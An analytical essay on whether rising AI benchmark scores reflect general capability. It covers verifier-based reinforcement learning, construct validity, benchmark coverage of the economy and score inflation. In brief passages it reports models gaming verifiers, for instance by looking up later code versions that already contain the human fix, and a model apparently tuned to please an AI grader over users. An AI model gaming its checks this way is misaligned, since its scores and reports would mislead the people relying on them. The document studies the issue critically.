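# Whether gains on public AI benchmarks show gains in general capability

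## The argument that benchmark gains overstate general capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. When a company releases a new language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of older and rival models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, splits a benchmark into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that turns answers into a number. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to answer grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the stored answer. Readers of a score mostly care about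 the phenomenon, and construct validity is how well the score supports a claim about it.

Scores have risen very fast. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to the outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 98%, though Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures do not cover exactly the same problems. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that a model must explore and solve, rose within months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, found no model above 1% at its release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, the foundation reported 62.7% for the new model with its standard harness, the software that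 presents the tasks and manages the model's memory. OpenAI's announcement reports 99.9% with a different harness.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, even though the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. One explanation for this mismatch starts from how developers now train their models.

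### Verifiers and training against them

A verifier is an automatic procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. For a competition math problem, the developer stores the known answer and asks the model to put its own in a marked box, and a short program compares the two. For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests. In a typical task, the model receives a software project as it stood when a bug made certain tests fail. The model edits the code, and the verifier reruns those tests, along with others that passed before the edit and must still pass. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the training industry for Epoch's newsletter, describe training tasks of exactly this form. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, also have this form.

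Many tasks have no such checker. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares the effort of checking an answer with the effort of finding it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. An answer key prepared in advance makes a hard mathematics problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for some programs. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

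The training method that exploits this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Developers had already used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a neural network that scores answers by how well people would like them. RLVR puts a verifier in its place. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the procedure for a model called R1-Zero in enough detail to follow:

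1. The model writes 16 separate answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. Chance plays a part in how a model writes, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier checks the final result of each answer and ignores the reasoning that led to it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for using the required layout, which can be left out here.)
3. A program compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
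4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the adjustments can carry the model from where it was.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 while each wrong one gets about −0.6. A rare correct answer therefore affects the model more than a common wrong one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

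DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That is about 5.3 million graded answers, so checking each one has to take little compute. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no worked examples of good reasoning. The model came to write longer answers, check its own steps and try other approaches because such answers were more often correct.

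### The four steps of the argument

The argument joins this kind of training to the way benchmarks work. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public benchmarks consist mostly of verifiable tasks.
2. Developers train models on verifiable tasks, often on ones that resemble the benchmarks.
3. Gains from such training transfer only partly to other kinds of task.
4. So scores on public benchmarks rise by more than ability over the full range of tasks.

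In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, described a general loss of trust in benchmarks. He argued that they are "almost by construction verifiable environments" and so are immediately open to reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). On his account, teams at the laboratories build training environments close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, and the models' abilities improve sharply there. "Training on the test set is a new art form", he added. In a post a month earlier, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he had explained that an AI can "practice" a verifiable task because it can start afresh, make many attempts and collect a reward for each. Karpathy's review also credits RLVR with most of the capability gains of 2025 and calls the models extremely useful, but he complains that their abilities are uneven.

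Premise 1 has good support. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks in their review used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Human ratings played some part in 13.0%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, so it cannot show what kinds of benchmarks companies report in 2026 product launches. Wei writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have objective answers that a machine can check quickly, in bulk and with little noise. He gives no count, but argues that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular.

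The range of tasks that can be checked automatically is also growing. Some developers now have a language model grade work against a written list of criteria, which lets them train on reports or slides that can't be scored by exact match. These graders are automatic but not very reliable. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression of the model and of other people's reactions to it, but it suggests that automatic checks may become less reliable as they are extended to more tasks.

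Premise 2 claims that developers train heavily on verifiable tasks and that these tasks resemble benchmarks. The first claim is hardly in dispute. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, the simulated workplaces and tasks in which models practise. The second claim rests more on testimony. Barber and Denain's interviewees described coding tasks in the style of SWE-bench and said that customers use the same environments for both training and benchmarking, though one employee at a supplier guessed that training requests outnumber benchmarking requests by ten or twenty to one. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and many sell such environments. Developers may also build tasks that resemble benchmarks without trying to raise their scores, because anyone who wants a model to fix bugs will build tasks about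 fixing bugs.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, explained how training can come to resemble the benchmarks. In pre-training, the first phase, a model learns from as much text as its developers can gather, so they don't have to choose the data. In reinforcement learning, they must choose what to train on, and Sutskever thought that people who want good scores on release day "take inspiration from the evals", probably without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly, he said, the combination could explain much of the gap between test results and performance in use.

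Sutskever illustrated this with two students. The first practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The second practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever agreed and said that today's models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate more. The analogy illustrates premise 3 but does little to prove it. The second student was probably more talented from the start, so a better career need not mean that long practice narrowed the first student's abilities. Sutskever himself attributed the difference to an unexplained "it" factor.

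Some direct evidence supports premise 3. DeepSeek-AI reported that R1-Zero, trained only against rule-based checks, performed poorly in writing and open-domain question answering. To make the released model, R1, the company added writing examples and reward models trained to reflect human preferences. Training against rule-based checks alone therefore did not produce the broader skill, although R1-Zero had also skipped the ordinary fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer readably, which may account for part of the weakness. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other capabilities.

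The conclusion needs all three premises. If training on checkable tasks improved performance on all tasks equally, it would not matter that benchmarks are checkable or that developers aim at them. If the premises hold, they show that benchmark gains overstate general capability, but the size of the overstatement depends on how weak the transfer is and on how much of the full range of tasks lies outside what developers train on.

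Different kinds of evidence therefore test different steps of the argument. Experiments that train a model against verifiers in one field and then test it in others bear directly on premise 3. Statistics on whether the models that lead on one benchmark also lead on the others are less direct evidence, since a developer may have trained for all of those benchmarks at once. Leaked test questions are the extreme case of premise 2, in which the training task is the test itself. Expert judgements of finished work, and tests of a kind nobody had prepared for, bear on the conclusion. Evidence that benchmarks understate what a model can do also bears on the conclusion, but counts against it.

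### A false score, a narrow skill and an unused skill

People who distrust benchmarks often run together complaints that need separating. Suppose a model's score on a coding benchmark rises from 40% to 80%.

A model may score well on a benchmark without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, or exploited a flaw in the program that checks its answers. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that look up later versions of a software project, which already contain the human programmer's fix. If a model's score doubles because it looks up fixes this way, its bug-fixing ability has not doubled.

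Alternatively, the score may be accurate but the gain narrow. The model may fix twice as many bugs of this sort, including new ones, but have barely improved at deciding how to organise a large program or explaining a delay to a client. This is what the four-step argument claims. Detecting it requires tasks of other sorts, because the model would also do better on new bugs of the same sort.

A gain can also be real and broad yet make little practical difference. The model may be too expensive or lack access to the records a job requires, or the firm may not have changed its procedures to use it. These are facts about the model's circumstances and have no bearing on premise 3.

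Sutskever is puzzled that models do well on hard tests while their economic impact seems "dramatically behind". Any of these could explain that gap, so a weak economic effect is poor evidence for narrowness in particular. Hong's result that models fail to meet an employee's standard shows their level of ability, and a model can improve enormously at real work and still fall short of that standard. Testing the argument about gains requires comparing at least two models, or one model before and after training, on both kinds of task.

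### The case for broad gains

People who think benchmark gains show general gains can accept premises 1 and 2 and reject premise 3. Checking one's steps, noticing a contradiction and dropping a failing approach are useful in almost any task. If practice on many checkable problems builds these habits, training with a verifier in mathematics can improve work that no verifier could score. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this some support, because the habits appeared without anyone teaching them, and R1-Zero also did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But those questions also have definite answers, so the results show transfer between subjects without showing whether the habits carry over to work that has no answer key.

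More recently, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, in a comment that OpenAI printed in its announcement, called GPT-6 Astra a significant step up in exploring and solving tasks in entirely new environments, and in learning to do so efficiently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The article also reported that the model's skill at controlling robots extended to tasks for which it had no explicit training. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with a strong form of premise 3. However, outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and a model with no explicit training on a task may still have had a good deal of practice on related ones.

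Patel suggested to Sutskever that if skill at programming contests does not bring good judgement about a real project, developers can widen the set of training environments until it includes the real project. They are already doing something like this. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records, and interest in longer jobs that run across several programs. A sceptic can answer that each new environment shows nothing about tasks that the environments don't cover. But as they cover more of ordinary work, broad ability depends less on transfer. A model trained separately on nearly everything people want done would have broad ability even if it generalised badly. Patel also suggested finding a way of learning from one environment that improves performance in others. Sutskever worries that current models do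 this far less well than people do, and widening the training set would not settle whether he is right.

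## What results on some tasks can show about other tasks

A claim that a model has become more capable in general covers far more tasks than any benchmark contains, so basing it on benchmark scores means inferring performance on some tasks from performance on others. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out mathematically when a finite number of tests can justify such an inference.

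### Capability and task family

A task family, T, is the whole set of tasks that a claim about a model's capability covers. Each task has a source of questions and a judge, which turns the model's answer into a result such as pass or fail. A capability is any summary of the model's results across all of T. The model has this capability whether or not anyone tests for it, and a benchmark score estimates it from part of T.

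People can mean different things even by "good at addition". They may have in mind sums of two three-digit numbers or include numbers with fifty digits, and they may want to know what share of the sums the model gets right or whether it ever gets one wrong. The same model can be excellent by one of these standards and poor by another. "General capability" is a much looser phrase, so two people who picture different kinds of tasks, say office work and scientific discovery, can look at the same scores and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

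### Testing many kinds of task

In the simplest case, a tester draws questions at random from a single source. As the sample grows, the average score on it approaches the average over the whole source. Getting within ε of that true average with high confidence takes a constant times 1/ε² questions. For ε = 0.05, or five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400. This guarantee holds for any model, however it works inside, but only for questions from the same source.

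Most claims concern several sources, such as coding problems, legal questions and customer emails, which Wu and colleagues call environments. They prove that if m environments have nothing in common, estimating a model's average in each takes on the order of m/ε² questions. In the proof, a separate coin flip sets the model's error rate in each environment slightly above or slightly below one half. Results in one environment then carry no information about any other, so the tester has to ask the full number of questions in each. For 20 unrelated environments and ε = 0.05, the total is 8,000 questions, again up to a constant. Estimating only the model's performance in its worst environment takes no fewer questions, because the tester doesn't know in advance which one it is.

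Less testing is needed when environments overlap, because testers can reuse results. Suppose that one firm's work is 80% spreadsheets and 20% letters, and a second firm's is the reverse. A tester can draw a sample of half spreadsheets and half letters, then weight the same results differently for each firm. For the first firm, each spreadsheet result counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each letter result 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If the model succeeds on 90% of spreadsheets and 50% of letters, its estimated success rate is 82% for the first firm and, with the weights exchanged, 58% for the second.

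Weighting makes estimates noisier, because some results count for more than others. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) measures how uneven the weights are. It is written χ²(p‖q), where p is the mix of questions in an environment and q is the mix that the tester draws from, and it equals the average of (p/q − 1)² over questions drawn from q. In the example it is 0.36 for both firms. The χ²-radius V of a group of environments is the largest of these divergences when the tester chooses q to make that largest value as small as possible. Wu and colleagues show that a sample on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate performance in every environment to within ε, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

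The reduction in testing can be large. With a thousand environments, V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 20/ε², against 1,000/ε² for environments that share nothing (constants aside). If no two environments share a question, the best V is m − 1 and the reduction disappears. The paper also proves that some growth with log m is unavoidable, and that V is close to the right measure of how much testing a broad class of methods needs. The proof about V assumes that no environment puts far more weight than the tester does on extremely rare questions, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds without this assumption.

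Overlap here means shared questions, not shared skills. Fixing a bug and explaining a delay to a client may both require careful reading, but no question belongs to both tasks, so under the χ²-radius, measuring one does not reduce the testing needed for the other. Inferring the second ability from the first assumes that the two tend to improve together in language models, which may well be true. The coin-flip model is a worst case that nobody has built, and real models may be far more regular. But establishing that regularity requires experiments and statistics on real models, because random sampling cannot establish it.

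### Claims that a rule always holds

Averages are poorly suited to claims that a model always follows a safety rule or always adds correctly, because such claims require ruling out rare failures. For these claims, Wu and colleagues prove a negative result about Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logic gates that turn a string of n bits into a single bit. Here, an output of 1 marks a failure. The tester can try any inputs but cannot look inside the circuit, and must estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs fail.

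The proof compares a circuit that never fails with one that fails only on a single run of consecutive inputs at a random place. A small circuit can fail this way because it only has to check whether the input lies between two limits. The two circuits give identical results unless the tester tries an input in the run. For example, adding two 20-bit numbers, each up to about a million, has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. A tester who tries a million of them has at least a 75% chance of missing a run of 270,000 failures. More generally, no method with T tries can reliably estimate the number of failures to within M if T(2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs.

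In the addition example, 270,000 failures out of 1.1 trillion leave the average accuracy above 99.9999%, so the result is no reason to doubt that a model that scores well on random sums is good at sums on average. It matters more for claims of perfect reliability than for whether average ability has risen as much as the scores. The result also describes the worst case over all circuits of a certain size. For parity functions, by contrast, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, a few random tests suffice, because an incorrect parity function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs. The authors expect similar impossibility results for neural networks but do not prove any.

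All these theorems assume that the tester knows the whole task family, which nobody does for "general capability". They also assume a fixed model and a score between fixed limits. The model is fixed during a single test session, but not quite over two years of a public benchmark's use. Developers see the results, change their models and test again, so the questions partly shape later models.

### Construct validity

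Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They developed the idea of construct validity, which has several parts. A coding benchmark has good content validity if its tasks represent all the important aspects of programming, including design as well as small repairs. It has predictive validity if high scorers later do well on real projects. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other programming tests, and discriminant validity if they agree less with scores from tests of unrelated things.

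Bean and colleagues checked how well benchmark makers attend to this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each. A second expert repeated the work on 46 papers, and the two sets of answers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the percentages are approximate.

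Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. In Wu and colleagues' terms, most benchmark makers had not settled what T was. They used at least some random sampling, which the guarantees for averages require, in 17.1% of the benchmarks. They used only readily available data in 12.3%, and used it for part of the test in another 27.0%. Questions gathered this way can give misleading results. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators and uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles harder numbers.

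Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so another model's 65% may be higher only by chance. While 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, the comparison that matters most for claims about real work.

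The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark makers. They should define the ability being tested and say what the definition leaves out. They should keep other skills from affecting the score, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. They should sample tasks that represent the whole family and acknowledge the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should prepare for test questions leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, and check whether errors come from a weakness in the ability being tested. Finally, they should explain why the test supports the claim they make from it.

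Bean and colleagues applied their own list to GSM8K and found the benchmark to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics problems. They were less satisfied with using its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. A test that is valid for a narrow family of tasks can still be doubtful for a broader one, and most disputes about benchmark gains concern the broader one.

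### The size of the overstatement

Benchmark gains overstate general capability if scores on the benchmark rise by more than the model's average over the whole task family. A short formula shows by how much. Let w be the share of the family that is verifiable, and let g be the gain on that share, in percentage points. Let τ (tau) be the transfer ratio, the gain on the other tasks divided by the gain on the verifiable ones. The other tasks then gain τg, and the average over the family is

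full gain = wg + (1 − w)τg = g[w + (1 − w)τ]

The overstatement is g(1 − w)(1 − τ), which is zero if every task is verifiable or if transfer is complete.

Suppose that 30% of the family is verifiable, that benchmark scores rise from 40% to 80%, and that τ = 0.125. The verifiable tasks gain 40 points and the others gain 0.125 × 40 = 5. The full gain is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 5 = 15.5 points, so the benchmark overstates it by 24.5. These values are illustrative, and finding the real τ takes training experiments. The following table gives the full gain for other values when the benchmark gain is 40 points.

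| Verifiable share (w) | τ = 0 | τ = 0.125 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 8.5 | 22 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 15.5 | 26 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 26 | 32 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 36.5 | 38 | 40 |

The same full gain of 26 points can come from 30% of tasks being verifiable with fairly good transfer, or from 60% being verifiable with poor transfer. Patel's suggestion to Sutskever, to widen the set of training environments, amounts to raising w, the verifiable share. As w rises, the full gain depends less on transfer, from almost entirely at w = 0.1 to hardly at all at w = 0.9.

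τ can be below 0 or above 1. If training on mathematics made a model write worse letters, τ would be negative. At −0.1, the full gain in the example would fall to 9.2 points. If the model improved more on the other tasks than on the tested ones, τ would exceed 1 and the benchmark would understate the improvement.

The formula also assumes that a gain on benchmarks holds for every verifiable task, including kinds that no benchmark or training set resembles. For a released model, the ratio of two gains reflects both transfer and everything else the developer did, such as the writing examples that DeepSeek added when it turned R1-Zero into R1. Only an experiment that changes one part of the training can separate these effects.

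### Whether points on different tests compare

τ is the number of points gained on one test divided by the number gained on another, which makes sense only if a point means the same on both. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it does not. Temperature has an interval scale, so going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 31. Benchmark scores also have equal intervals as counts of correct answers, but people care about the ability behind them. Higher scores go with greater ability, but the relation between the two could otherwise take almost any shape. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that he is 50% better.

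Differences in test difficulty can change τ considerably, even when a model's abilities rise equally. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to score. On that curve, an extra unit of ability takes a model from 50% to 73% on a test of middling difficulty, but only from 88% to 95% on an easier test. Suppose a coding test is the middling one, a writing test is the easier one, and a model improves by one unit in both abilities. Its scores rise by 23 points in coding and 7 in writing, so τ is about 0.3. If the difficulties were swapped, τ would be above 3.

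Lewis objects to measuring gains in units of the curve, because which intervals count as equal depends on the choice of curve, and other curves can fit the same scores equally well. He grants that swapping one common curve for another changes the broad picture of progress very little. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

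Time horizons raise the same problem. A model's time horizon, as estimated by the research organisation METR, is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Lewis uses figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this increase was a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it was also about 1.3 doublings. Lewis thinks the first reading is absurd and prefers something closer to the second, partly because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. He admits that this is a matter of interpretation, since the figures are consistent with both readings.

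New benchmarks can also distort measures of progress over time, because their makers design them to distinguish between the latest models. Lewis notes that in Epoch's fit, benchmarks released from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences in ability as earlier ones, and that many of them test the multi-step reasoning that the newest models were trained for. He suggests that this could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

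If an experiment finds that training on mathematics leaves writing unchanged or makes it worse, that finding holds on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, because a gain of zero remains zero and a loss remains a loss. But the difference between a τ of 0.125 and one of 0.3 may mean very little.

Another option is to count finished work instead of measuring ability. If a score is the share of tasks that a model completes to an agreed standard, a point means one task in a hundred on both sides of the division, and the formula involves only counts of tasks. The main score in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, in the sense that a reasonable client would accept it. However, this kind of score doesn't rise when a model's work improves from useless to nearly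 acceptable. Scale AI also publishes a rating based on comparisons between pairs of deliverables, which does reflect such progress but again raises the question of what a point is worth.

Even the ranking of models can change between two tests that look similar. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI laboratories, made a held-out extension of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. On Mercor's leaderboard, Grok 4.6 scores 86.0% on the public GDPval tasks and Claude Fable 5 scores 78.6%, the lowest of five models. On the extension, Fable 5 comes first with 65.3% and Grok 4.6 drops to third with 61.8%. The extension may contain harder or different tasks, or some developers may have trained on work closer to the public ones. The scores alone don't show which of these explains the change, and Mercor is reporting on its own product.

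### Who chooses the weights

The other weak point in the formula is w, because it depends on how someone weights the tasks in the family. For a software company that cares mainly about code with good tests, w might be 0.9, while for a school it might be 0.1. With τ = 0.125, the table shows a gain of 36.5 points for the company and 8.5 for the school from the same model. Both numbers are right, given how each weights the tasks. Lewis makes the same point about general ability, where there is no canonical answer to how heavily mathematics should count against verbal skill.

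People who want a neutral way to choose and weight tasks often turn to the economy, but they still have several choices to make. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how OpenAI built GDPval. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations in which much of the work is digital, and had experts create 30 tasks for each occupation. An average that counts every task equally therefore gives each occupation the same weight, however many people work in it. OpenAI also used language models to help make tasks harder, and Epoch finds it unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

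Weighting tasks by money gives different results. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $633, but half cost $200 or less. A model that can do only the cheap projects will score much higher on the share of projects completed than on the dollars it would have earned, and Scale AI reports both. US employers pay computing and mathematical professionals about $564 billion a year and managers about $1,326 billion, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. An index weighted by wages would give managers' work more than twice the weight of computing and mathematical work. Any economic weighting leaves out what people do with AI outside their jobs.

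Not averaging across environments avoids some of this problem. Wu and colleagues define several capabilities, including a "risk profile", which lists the model's average error in each environment. Readers can then weight the environments to suit their purpose. But a profile can include only the kinds of work that someone has tested.

### How much work benchmarks cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* estimates how much of the work in the US economy benchmarks cover. It uses O\*NET, a US government database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks they involve. For lawyers, these include drafting contracts and presenting evidence in court. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model tag each test item with the matching O\*NET tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it.

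By this standard the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of the 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Coverage is highest in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations have a covered task, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks. Mercor concludes that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, based on another group's estimates of how long people spend on each task, which also come from a language model.

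The choice of benchmarks pushes this estimate down. Mercor left out benchmarks on which the leading models already score near the top, required tasks in which the model does the work itself instead of answering questions, and limited the number of benchmarks per job family. It warns that any incomplete list will make coverage look too low and that it can't say by how much. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it supplies experts and runs benchmarks and would gain if laboratories decided they needed tests in more fields.

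An academic count is much higher. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, analysed 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET. They report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. Two human annotators agreed with the model's matches about 90% of the time.

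The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because most of the gap comes from the size of the units counted. Wang and colleagues' percentages correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills, and a family can count as covered even if a benchmark tests only a small part of it. Counted by family, Mercor's map shows coverage in 16 of 22, a higher share. The finer count is more useful for claims about particular kinds of work, because a test of drafting contracts is weak evidence of skill at arguing in court.

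The finer count makes coverage look worse than it is because it includes physical work. Language models cannot lay bricks, and few people who talk about a model's general capability expect them to. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 O\*NET tasks that involve computer use. If all of Mercor's 924 covered tasks were among them, coverage of computer tasks would be about 16%, which would still leave most of them untested.

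The benchmarks also cover work unevenly. Wang and colleagues found that most of the effort goes to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although they estimate that 88% of management and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks test getting information and working with computers far out of proportion to their role in work, and they rarely test dealing with other people.

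Premise 1 was that public benchmarks consist mostly of verifiable tasks. Wang and colleagues think that benchmark makers choose what is convenient, and that fields with clear instructions and easily verified results get more than their share of benchmarks. This fits the premise, but they inferred it from the pattern of coverage and did not measure how easy each task is to check. Mercor's benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI. Checking a clerk's filing is surely no harder than checking a lawyer's advice. Mercor's explanation is instead that benchmark makers start with the occupations that have the largest total wages. So some work is missing from benchmarks because it is hard to verify and some because benchmark makers have not reached it yet, and the maps do not show how much is missing for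 each reason.

For the same reason, coverage is a poor estimate of w. Setting w to 0.1 because benchmarks cover about a tenth of working hours would ignore checkable work that developers can train on without a public benchmark. Some public benchmarks also include work that is hard to check automatically. Scale AI states that current automated systems cannot judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

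*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares how agents and people do the same jobs, counts coverage by skill. It used the fact that many occupations share similar skills to avoid testing thousands of tasks, and it estimates that its tasks cover between 70.1% and 95.2% of total employment, depending on the skill. This is a sensible way to choose a small set of tests. But counting a test of writing in one job as coverage of writing in every job assumes that a model that writes well in one will write well in the others, and premise 3 puts that kind of transfer in doubt.

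## Score gains that are not gains in the tested ability

The formula for the size of the overstatement used the benchmark gain, g, as a measure of the gain in the tested ability. By that measure, a model whose coding score rises from 40% to 80% can now fix twice as many bugs of the kind tested. But a score can rise without any gain in that ability, because test questions leaked (known as contamination) or the verifier is flawed. Less obviously, testers may give the new model more computation than the one they compare it with, or the new model may guess at questions that the earlier one declined to answer.

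Simple arithmetic covers all four. Let p be the share of tasks a model can solve using the ability being tested. Let a be the share of the other tasks that it passes anyway, and b the share of the solvable tasks that it fails anyway, for instance because the tests reject a correct program. Then

score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model can do a share p of a benchmark's tasks, passes a share a of the tasks it can't do, and fails a share b of the tasks it can. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2 for both an old model and a new one, and p doubles from 40% to 80%, the score rises from 38% to 66%, which is 28 points for a real gain of 40. Errors that affect both models equally therefore make progress look smaller, even when they let wrong work through. The score can rise without a gain in ability only if a or b changes between the models. For example, if p stays at 40% and b at 0.2 while a rises from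 0.1 to 0.5, the score rises from 38% to 62%. Contamination, weak verifiers and guessing can all raise a, and a larger computing budget can lower b.

### Unequal computing budgets

A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so extra tries raise its chance of getting a question right. If each try at a question succeeds with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Researchers call this measure pass@5. A paper that reported pass@5 for a trained model and pass@1 for the same model before training could show a gain of 53 points even if training had changed nothing.

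Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked how far such differences affect published results. They remeasured 14 scores that developers had reported for seven models trained with RLVR, averaging each model's results over 32 attempts at every question. They used the same verifier, prompt family and compute limits throughout. Eight of the reported scores were higher than the new ones and six were lower, and on average the reported scores were about 2 points higher. On AIME 2024, six of the seven reported scores were higher, and the average across all seven was 5 points above the new average.

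Finding out how much of a gain survived also requires a score for the model before training. Tu and colleagues measured those models under the same conditions, so their figures for AIME 2024 can be combined:

| Trained model | Starting model's score | Reported score | Remeasured score | Share of gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | 31.2 | 46.7 | 30.9 | none |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 31.2 | 39.3 | 31.5 | 4% |
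| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 31.2 | 43.1 | 38.5 | 62% |
| Nemotron v1 (1.5B) | 31.2 | 48.1 | 45.6 | 85% |
| Polaris (7B) | 53.2 | 72.6 | 66.5 | 68% |
| AceReason (14B) | 67.8 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 88% |
| DAPO (32B) | 15.6 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 105% |

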